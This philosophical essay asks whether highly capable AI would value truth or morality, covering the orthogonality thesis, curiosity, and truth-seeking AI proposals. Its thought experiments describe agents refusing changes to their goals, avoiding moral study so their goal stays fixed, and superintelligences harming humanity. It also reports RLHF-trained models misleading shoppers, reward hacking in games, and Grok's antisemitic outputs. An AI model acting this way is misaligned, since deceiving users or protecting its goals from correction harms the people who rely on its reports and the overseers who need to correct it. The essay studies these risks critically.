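| Question | Thermostat | Spy | Scientist | Paperclip maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it track facts? | Yes, the temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
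| Does it try to become more accurate? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would it accept a false belief that served its goal? | It cannot accept or refuse | Yes | Not for a small gain | Yes |
| Would it seek knowledge after its last decision? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Would it pay for a truth with no use? | No | No | Yes, on subjects that interest her | No |
| Does it care about what the facts concern? | No | Not about the ships | Perhaps not | Only about paperclips |

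The thermostat will turn off the heating in a cold room if someone holds a lit match under it. It cannot represent its own error, and it will not look for a second thermometer. The spy will look for a second source, because her employers will stop paying her if her reports are wrong. But she might prefer to believe her own cover story during an interrogation, if she could arrange to remember the truth afterward.

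The scientist wants to know whether a star in her galaxy will explode, but she may not care whether it does. She is also unlikely to want to know every truth. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, an online essay, describes a child who loves dinosaurs and learns about them without expecting to use the knowledge, but is much less interested in his history homework. Hardly anyone would value truth for its own sake if that required wanting to know how many leaves fell in every forest.

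The paperclip maker does care how many paperclips exist, which is a matter of fact. Suppose it can either make 100 clips and remember them, or make 150 and have a false memory that it made none. It should make the 150, because it wants the clips to exist and its beliefs about them matter only insofar as they help it make more. In this sense, any agent with a goal in the outside world cares about something factual. It cares because of its goal, and would do so even if it were bad at finding things out.

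An agent's effort to get facts right is good evidence that it wants accuracy as a means. If "cares" means only that, as it does when we say a driver cares whether the brakes work, the original argument works, but its conclusion is rather modest. The argument fails if it is meant to show that a capable agent loves truth or minds when the people it knows about suffer. The spy and the paperclip maker are counterexamples to both claims. Whether knowledge of moral facts would be different is a separate dispute.

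### Can calculation do the work of curiosity?

The stronger conclusion would still hold if an agent could not become very capable without curiosity. Animals probably evolved curiosity because knowledge sometimes turns out to be useful in ways they could not have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that this argument overlooks the possibility of an agent that investigates unfamiliar things without taking delight in discovery.

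In one example, a person notices an oddly colored patch of ground, digs there out of curiosity and finds treasure. An agent without curiosity could study past cases like this one and learn which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might decide to look into every strange noise, but to dig up discolored ground only when digging takes little effort. It could revise this policy as results came in.

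The paperclip maker could do this with the same kind of calculation it used for the survey. Suppose that one in 200 strange noises has led to a discovery worth 500 clips. Investigating a noise is then worth 2.5 clips on average, even if the maker has no idea what a particular noise might reveal. If an investigation uses up 1 clip, the maker should investigate every noise. If only one in 2,000 floor stains has led to such a discovery, investigating a stain is worth 0.25 clips on average, and the maker should ignore it.

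The maker needs a record of past investigations to estimate these rates. Without one, it could be in the same position as the seaweed farmers. The farmers might have measured a few pods out of curiosity, without expecting to gain anything. An agent that calculates has to set aside some resources for such checks. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that does so because it has learned from experience that this is useful in the long run.

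They then consider whether an AI without curiosity would choose to acquire it. Their example is an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone points out that it could redesign itself to feel happiness. The AI correctly predicts that the change would make it happy and that it would never want to change back. It also predicts that it would spend some resources on being happy and so make fewer cubes. It refuses because it judges the change by its current goal.

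Most people would refuse a pill that made them obsessed with titanium cubes, even if they knew they would be glad of it afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that already accounts for the value of information would similarly see no reason to acquire a love of discovery. They compare it to a driver, who opens car doors to get somewhere and has no reason to learn to love opening them. Enjoying it might only distract the driver.

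The same reasoning would protect curiosity in an agent that already had it. If the curious maker considered deleting its interest in forests, it would predict that it would then learn less about them, which is a loss by its present standards. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI that started with a drive to explore might replace it with a more efficient calculation, but they allow for an AI that prefers to explore in an emotional way. A superintelligence's values could therefore depend heavily on what its training had led it to value earlier.

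Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. For example, an AI that earned rewards for exploring at random early in training might develop its own desires related to information. They think a superintelligence would most likely rely on pure calculation, but they are more confident that it would not care about specifically human curiosity.

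The examples make a good case that a capable AI could do without curiosity. It is less certain that such an AI would do without it, because that prediction assumes that calculating the value of information is more efficient than being curious. Calculation also takes resources, and a built-in taste for novelty might use fewer than thousands of separate estimates would. This matters most for AI systems of moderate ability, which cannot easily redesign themselves and have to work with the habits they acquired in training.

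The supplement also describes a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It spends a million years and the resources of a galaxy trying different kinds. When it no longer expects a noticeable improvement, it stops exploring and eats the best kind forever. It knows that a human would find this boring but does not care, and even a perfect understanding of human boredom need not affect what it does.

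### Other routes from belief to caring

Some philosophers think that a concern for truth is part of having beliefs. Bernard Williams wrote in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that beliefs aim at truth. To believe something is to believe that it is true, so a person who discovers that a belief is false normally gives it up. Williams doubted that people could acquire beliefs at will, because if they knew they had adopted a belief regardless of whether it was true, they could hardly regard it as a belief about how things are. The paperclip maker that rewrites its memory would face the same problem, since it would have to forget writing the false record in order to believe it.

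In *On the Aim of Belief* (2000), J. David Velleman developed the idea that belief aims at truth. People can treat a claim as true for the sake of a daydream or an argument without believing it. For Velleman, they believe it only if they accept it with the aim of getting the truth right. But he allowed that this aim might belong to a mechanism in the mind that automatically forms and corrects beliefs, rather than to the person. If he is right, the plain maker has beliefs only if something in it works to keep them true. The maker itself need not care about truth, just as a person need not care about blood pressure for their heart to regulate it.

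An agent that seeks knowledge because it is useful might come to care about it for its own sake. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it can buy, but that many come to want it for itself. He thought that virtue could become an end in the same way. Similarly, a student who takes up chemistry to pass an exam may come to love the subject and keep studying it afterward. Whether this happens depends on the kind of mind, so the usefulness of knowledge doesn't imply that every agent will come to love it.

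Yudkowsky and Soares recognize that Mill's process could have a counterpart in AI training. Persistence alone would be weak evidence of it. The agents that Zhang and colleagues studied kept using a search tool after judging its results useless, which looks more like a habit than a love of knowledge. The evidence would be stronger if an agent chose subjects it could learn something about, gave up other rewards to study them, and continued when nobody had any use for the answers.

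Stephen Stich questioned whether even people value true belief as such. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he treated beliefs as brain states, which are true or false only under some scheme that assigns them content. One scheme might connect a name to the person who originally bore it, while another might connect it to whoever best fits what the believer associates with the name. The same belief could then be true under one scheme and false under the other. Stich thought our intuitions favor one scheme largely because of our history and culture, and he saw no good reason to value truth under that scheme for its own sake.

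Stich also doubted that true beliefs are always the most useful ones. A traveler who is right about a departure time may catch a plane that crashes, while one who is wrong misses it and survives. This does not show that true beliefs are less useful on average, and the traveler could not have known about the crash. Stich's argument about schemes is harder to answer, but it mostly concerns the value of truth in general. A parent who phones to find out whether a child is safe does not need a theory of how beliefs get their content. If Stich is right, there is also more reason to doubt that an AI's effort to be accurate shows a love of truth, because the same effort would not show it in people.

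Kelly argued that evidence can give someone a reason to believe something even if the belief serves none of their goals. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard course handout, quotes his 2003 definition of epistemic rationality, which is roughly believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable. Instrumentalists hold that this is a way of pursuing cognitive goals, such as having true beliefs. Kelly objected that people have no such goal on countless subjects. Someone may not care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but if they come across strong evidence that he was, they have a reason to believe it.

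An instrumentalist can reply that following the evidence is a useful general policy, or that the relevant goals belong to a community that benefits when its members follow the evidence. If Kelly is right, the theory of rational ignorance can explain why an agent doesn't look for evidence, but it doesn't determine what the agent should believe when evidence turns up. The paperclip maker has no reason to find out who first measured the melting point of iron. If a reliable source mentions the name, the maker has a reason to believe it, though no reason to store it. Kelly's point is that people have such reasons even on subjects they don't care about, so the maker can have one without caring about the answer.

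### Models that know more than they say

An agent can also track a fact accurately and be indifferent to whether its statements about that fact are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such indifferent speech "bullshit". A liar has to pay attention to the truth to say the opposite, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this indifference in language models.

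Their Bullshit Index compares a model's internal estimate p that a claim is true with what it tells the user, y, which is 1 if it says the claim is true and 0 if it says the claim is false:

index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

Suppose a model's estimates for four claims are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely claims and denies the others, the correlation between its estimates and its assertions is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one likely claim and one unlikely claim and denies the other two, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. If it asserts both likely claims and one of the unlikely ones, the index is about 0.42. A model that always said the opposite of what it estimated would also score 0, because its statements would depend completely on its estimates, but the negative correlation would show that it was lying.

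To estimate p, the researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question about the claim and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They studied small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people rate highly. Here the training rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The models played shopping assistants, and a user asked for a product with a certain feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it did not, or no information either way.

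| What the assistant knew about the feature | Said the product had it, before training | Said the product had it, after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8B. The training also raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. Its statements still depended somewhat on the facts, since it was more likely to claim a feature when the product had it, but a customer could no longer learn much from such a claim.

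The trained model also paltered more, which means it misled people more with statements that are literally true. An investment adviser palters by mentioning a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risks. An instance of paltering lowered the value of users' decisions by about 0.49 on the researchers' scale before training and by 0.89 afterward. After training, paltering did more harm than claims made without evidence. Choosing truths that mislead seems to require some grasp of the facts, so a model could get better at it by becoming better informed.

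Asking models to reason before they answered did not reliably make them more truthful. In a different set of scenarios, it raised the share of GPT-4o mini's responses that contained paltering by 11.5 percentage points and the share with empty rhetoric by 20.9. Another model identified these faults, and it agreed with the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time. But the raters often disagreed with one another, so the exact figures deserve less weight than those for the shopping assistants.

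The main experiment used two old, small models, and their training rewarded satisfying users rather than helping them choose well. We therefore cannot infer from this experiment how often current commercial models behave this way. The estimates of p are also uncertain, because a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect the information that guides its other behavior.

The experiment gives a clear example of tracking without truthful reporting. It cannot show whether the models valued accurate beliefs, because an agent can want the truth for itself and still mislead others, as a spy does. Someone who relies on an AI's answers needs it to report what it has found, and its skill at finding things out does not guarantee that it will.

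### The proposal to build a truth-seeking AI

Elon Musk has proposed making the pursuit of truth an AI's central purpose. Fortune (2023) reported that when he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said he planned to build an artificial general intelligence whose overarching purpose was to understand the universe. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes xAI's model, Grok, as truth-seeking, which it defines as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality".

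Musk presents building a maximally curious AI partly as a way to make AI safe. In 2023 he said that such an AI would favor humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, because developers would have to decide whose morality to use. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he added that an AI trying to understand the universe would want intelligence to survive and spread, and would want to see how humanity develops. He also said it would have to seek the truth rigorously, since a rocket with a design error will blow up.

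The rocket example shows that an engineer needs accurate beliefs about rockets. Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so someone can be very truth-seeking about physics without having good values. Musk replied that scientists trapped in a political system do not necessarily believe in it. That may be true of some of them, but they could still do the work their governments wanted. Patel also pointed out that an AI could be right about the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it was doing. Musk agreed that accuracy about physics was not all they wanted from an AI, though he considered it very important.

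Musk's claim that a curious AI would protect humanity depends on people being worth more to the AI as a source of knowledge than anything else it could do with the same resources. The AI would not have to be kind. When Patel asked why it would not find something else more interesting, Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free only enough resources to increase the number of robots by a tiny amount, while the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity evolves. He described this as a matter of probability rather than certainty.

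The blogger Scott Alexander disputed the claim in his Astral Codex Ten post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also study flourishing until it had learned enough, then move on. Leaving human society intact may not be an efficient way to study it. Alexander expected that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, get rid of the originals and run simulations. Musk was counting on the loss of information to deter such an AI from harming people, but scanning them first would avoid much of that loss.

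Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths. The conclusion is weaker for an AI that values truth among other things. Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as its developers did not rely on that goal alone to keep people safe.

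Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to build a maximally curious AI. Developers can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different goals would produce the same behavior in training. He imagines an AI that explores lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and could eventually destroy the solar system so that it knew everything about what was left. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because they would complicate what it was trying to learn. If it judged how interesting things were by their complexity, it might prefer random noise to people.

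Even choosing the right goal would be difficult, because human curiosity is selective. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* notes that people are far more curious about what Arthur said to Bob about Charlie than about the number of valence electrons in carbon. To give an AI humanlike curiosity, developers would have to decide which truths should interest it, reconcile different people's preferences, and make sure the AI adopted the result. They would face much the same problems if they tried to give it good values directly.

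Grok's record offers some evidence of how hard it is in practice to make an AI care about truth. In 2025, after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been too eager to please and be manipulated. xAI also had to tell Grok not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as confirmation that developers cannot give an AI exactly the desires they want. Grok's behavior is stronger evidence that instructions cannot do this than that training never could. Still, an AI that consults its owner's opinions on a controversial question is not a good example of seeking truth for its own sake.

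Alexander would rather developers work on AI that follows orders. If Musk had an obedient AI, he could order it to be maximally curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If he made curiosity its basic goal, he could not stop it this way. Training an AI to be reliably obedient faces the same difficulty as training it to be curious, because an AI can follow orders in training for many reasons. Alexander accepts this, but he points out that people already have uses for AI that follows orders, so developers can find and correct some of its failures before they build anything much more powerful.

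## Intelligence, moral facts and the word "superintelligence"

A paperclip maker might be able to design any factory it needs and still not know who wrote *Hamlet*, because knowing would not help it make clips. It may seem odd to call such an agent superintelligent when it doesn't know something that many schoolchildren do.

The oddity mostly disappears once we separate the facts an agent holds from its ability to learn any fact it needs. An encyclopedia holds many facts but cannot learn. To test which the maker lacks, someone could offer it 1,000 clips for passing an exam on Shakespeare next week. If it passes easily, it was ignorant of Shakespeare only because it had no reason to study him.

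This ability has limits. If an agent needs an answer within a second, being able to find it in an hour doesn't help. An agent also can't look up the answer to a question it has never thought of. Ignorance can therefore make an agent less capable, but only when it interferes with something the agent is trying to do.

### Intelligence or efficiency

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tentatively defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition is about performance, so an agent can meet it without having learned everything in advance. The maker would qualify if it could write a better play than any human once it had a reason to write one.

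Bostrom defines intelligence more narrowly when he defends the orthogonality thesis, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He separates this from rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible goals. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at working out how to get what he wants.

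Stuart Armstrong writes in *General purpose intelligence* that even "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term. He keeps the usual word but treats "superintelligence" as a synonym for "superefficient algorithm". It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms designed by humans would accomplish the same task. The comparison shows how much word choice affects our intuitions, but not which intuition is right. "Algorithm" may also mislead us by making us think of a chess program that cannot consider ethics.

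Armstrong also has an argument that does not depend on the word "superintelligence". In it, one AI accurately answers any question about the consequences of an action. Someone connects it to a second AI, which has merely human ability and whatever goal that person likes. The second AI asks about each possible action and chooses the one that best serves its goal. Anyone who thinks that a highly capable system must have good goals has to explain why nobody could build this pair.

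### Two meanings in one argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the word "intelligence" hides a mistake in the usual case for thinking that AI could cause human extinction. They set out the case like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
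3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but only if each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. In the first, we imagine an agent like ourselves but with greater abilities, and they call this general intelligence. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without reflecting on the goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

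If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon doubt the second premise. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether the counting was worth doing and stop, and they see no reason why a more capable mind could not do the same.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the first. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they process only what happens on the board and threaten nobody. To become dangerous, such a program would have to work out that it needs electricity, or that it could bribe its opponent. It would have to consider more than the problem its designers gave it, as a general does when she gives up one battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon consider this a mark of general intelligence, and they ask why an AI that could do it would not also question its goals.

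Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary descendant of DeepMind's Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". This line between the thoughts it can and cannot have seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an online essay from 2018, had already made a similar criticism of Bostrom's book. It argues that skill at means-ends reasoning would not by itself enable an AI to manipulate people or do scientific research. An agent with the full range of human abilities could do both, but it could also examine its own desires and think about the meaning of life, so it would be very unlikely to keep wanting only paperclips. A reader replied that some people with a deep grasp of literature and a talent for moral philosophy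 have still had terrible desires.

### Thinking about a goal and giving it up

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. Reasoning about ethics can also help an agent get what it wants, so a superintelligent paperclip maker would be able to do it.

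He agrees that such an AI could reflect on its final goal, though he leaves open how often it would. But like the AI that wanted titanium cubes, it would judge any new goal by its present one, so it would usually keep the goal it has.

There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the maker's code and orders the maker to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maker refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the maker obeys, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, so the maker should obey. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use cases like this to argue against a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. These cases don't refute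 a weaker version, which requires only that some suitable environment exist for each combination.

Bostrom mentions another exception. An agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of storage and will almost certainly never affect a decision. So it can be rational for an agent to forget some of its goals, as well as some of its knowledge. In all these cases the change serves the old goal, so there is no reason to expect it to make the agent more moral.

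Häggström also denies that the line between the thoughts AlphaGo+++ can have and those it supposedly cannot is arbitrary. Being able to consider a claim differs from being able to conclude that it is true, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the AI can agree that the claim is true without changing its behavior, because its only goal is to win at Go.

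The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maker could not rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips only until it found a worthier goal. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal. That assumption is probably the weakest point in his reply, since an agent with goals as unsettled as a person's might not judge every alternative by how many paperclips it would produce.

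Häggström thinks morality would override the maker's goal only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but does not rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Even a moral AI might not spare us, because if pleasure were the only good, it might replace humans with matter that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

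### Knowing what is right without caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a later reply to Müller and Cannon, Dung separates moral ability from moral motivation. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world, but argues that if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it still has no motive to do what those papers recommend.

Strong moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason or motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41% of philosophers specializing in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward internalism, and 45% rejected it or leaned against it. About 65% favored moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths.

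Dung argues that even strong internalism would not protect anyone. Internalists already have to explain people who talk expertly about right and wrong but feel no pull to do right. They usually say that these people do not sincerely make moral judgments. They could say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Dung's argument seems right if internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. But the argument does not rule out that learning to reason well about ethics tends, in practice, to make an agent care.

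Some evidence supports each side of that question. Dung describes the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. Railton supports it partly with evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. On the other side, developers can use reinforcement learning to train a program to pursue almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have become extremely good at collecting points by moving in circles, which their designers did not want. Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a wide choice of rewards could also produce an AI that can handle complex tasks of every kind.

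Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn human values along with knowledge from their training text. He argues that these values help the models focus on what is relevant, and that without values an AI would face far too many possibilities to evaluate. But a goal of making paperclips also makes some facts relevant and others not. Heylighen's argument works better as a claim that a model may need to learn human habits of attention because calculating relevance from scratch would take too much computation. It could learn those habits without adopting the goals that people use them for.

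### What a moral fact is worth to the paperclip maker

Some realists compare moral truths to mathematical ones. Sekatskaya (2026) illustrates the analogy in *Against Coercion* with a correct proof, which leads a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial to the same result. If moral truths are real in the same sense, humans and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree about them. She adds that recognizing an obligation does not force anyone to fulfill it.

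The analogy with mathematics supports the claim that a capable AI could discover moral truths, but it gives less support to the claim that the AI would have reason to look for them. A paperclip maker needs calculus to design its machines, but it has no reason to prove the countless theorems that would not help it. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Bostrom, similarly argues that a superintelligence could easily do ethics better than humans to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would have to choose its original motivations.

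People's moral beliefs are often worth learning. Say the maker can get 100 clips from site A or mine a hill near a village. The hill yields 200 clips if the villagers do not object, but only 20 if they think mining it is wrong, because they will block the road. If the maker gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, it should choose the hill, which has an expected yield of 110 clips. If it could ask the villagers first, it would choose site A when they objected and could expect 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 clips, so their answer is worth 40 clips.

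Once the maker knows what the villagers believe, it gains nothing by learning whether they are right, because they will block the road either way. Moral truth could still help the maker predict what people believe, or will believe in a century, if opinion tends to move toward the truth. But it would then be useful only as evidence, like the color of a rock that hints at ore, and asking people would often be easier.

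Moral truth has value of its own to an agent whose goal refers to it. Suppose the maker had a new goal that counted only clips made without wronging anyone. Site A wrongs nobody and yields 100 clips. Another site yields 150, but the maker has a credence of 0.5 that mining there would wrong someone, in which case none of those clips would count. Without further information, the maker should choose site A. If it could learn the moral truth first, it could expect 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 100 = 125 clips, so the truth is worth 25 clips to this maker and nothing to the original one.

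If a moral truth might change the maker's goal, learning it could be worth less than nothing. Good's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that an agent's goals stay the same. Suppose the original maker expects to make 1,000 clips, and studying ethics would help it negotiate with people and make 30 more. There is also a 5% chance that the study will convert it to a better cause, in which case it will make only 100. It can then expect

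0.95 × 1,030 + 0.05 × 100 = 983.5 clips,

so it should not study ethics, even for free. It should do so only if the chance of conversion is below about 3.2%. The more reliably moral knowledge changes an agent's goals, the more reason the maker has to avoid it. It could instead have a separate program study ethics and report only how people are likely to behave.

### How a realist can answer

A realist can reply that this kind of ignorance would be hard to maintain. To predict which arguments will persuade the villagers, the maker may have to follow those arguments, and one of them may be sound. If the maker underestimates the chance that ethics could change it, it will not try to avoid the subject. And by Kelly's point about evidence, an agent that comes across good evidence for a moral claim has a reason to believe that claim, whether or not it was looking for evidence.

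An AI built from a language model will have been trained on a great deal of moral thought before it gets its first task. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions the assumption that a superintelligence would have only a primitive understanding of morality. It describes asking a model whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that it could apply moral ideas to an unusual case, but one answer cannot show whether those ideas would guide its actions. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, treats deriving moral principles, intending to follow them and revising them as three separate capacities, so an AI could derive moral principles without intending to follow them.

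Another reply is that a fully rational agent would question its goals. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximize paperclips" leaves a lot undecided, such as whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometers long or if nobody will ever be able to use it. If a clip has to have some chance of being useful, the agent has a reason to keep people and paper around. Designers cannot settle every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal is by looking for the version that best fits its other goals and its beliefs. He argues that this gives ethical considerations a way to influence the goal.

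If he is right, an agent unsure of its own goal could have a reason to investigate what is worth wanting, but it would not have to. The paperclip maker could settle whether staples count by asking what its designers meant, without asking whether paperclips matter.

Petersen thinks that Parfit's man fails at planning as well as at choosing sensible goals. When he books his painful operation for a Tuesday, he knows that he will want to cancel it once Tuesday comes, so he has to find a way to stop himself. This is a good reason to doubt that a highly capable agent would have that particular preference. It gives less reason to doubt that such an agent would want to make paperclips, since that preference can stay the same from day to day. Petersen cites the objection that a thoroughly consistent Caligula could seek to maximize suffering. He replies that consistency would lead to ethical behavior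 when combined with certain other beliefs that any superintelligence would hold.

A reader of Armstrong's draft suggested that an AI might be unable to improve itself beyond some point without being good at philosophy, and that being good at philosophy might lead every agent to the same goal. Armstrong answered that he was trying to show that such convergence is very unlikely, not that it is impossible. Nobody in the exchange had a way to estimate how likely it is.

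### Words and predictions

If everyone in these debates adopted Armstrong's word "efficient", some of their disagreements would disappear, but not the ones about what an AI would do.

| Question | About words or behavior? |
| --- | --- |
| Is an agent superintelligent if it ignores every useless fact? | Words, if both sides agree about what it could learn when it had a reason |
| Does an agent that is unmoved by ethics sincerely judge that killing is wrong? | Words, since it kills either way |
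| Was the maker's goal really paperclips if it later gives them up for something worthier? | Mostly words, but whether it would give them up is about behavior |
| Do objective moral truths exist? | Neither, unless learning them would change what an agent does |
| Can an AI escape human control and still never question a pointless goal? | Behavior |
| Does training an AI to be good at nearly everything also make it care about people? | Behavior |

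Müller and Cannon's objection belongs partly in each group. Häggström can remove the double meaning by using "intelligence" for any ability that helps an agent achieve its goals, but this definition doesn't settle whether an AI with all those abilities would keep its original goal. Researchers could get some evidence by training models to pursue a pointless goal, improving their general abilities, and giving them good arguments against the goal. They would first need to check that a model understood the arguments, perhaps by having it predict which ones people would find convincing. They could then see whether more capable models were more likely to abandon the goal when doing so earned them no reward.
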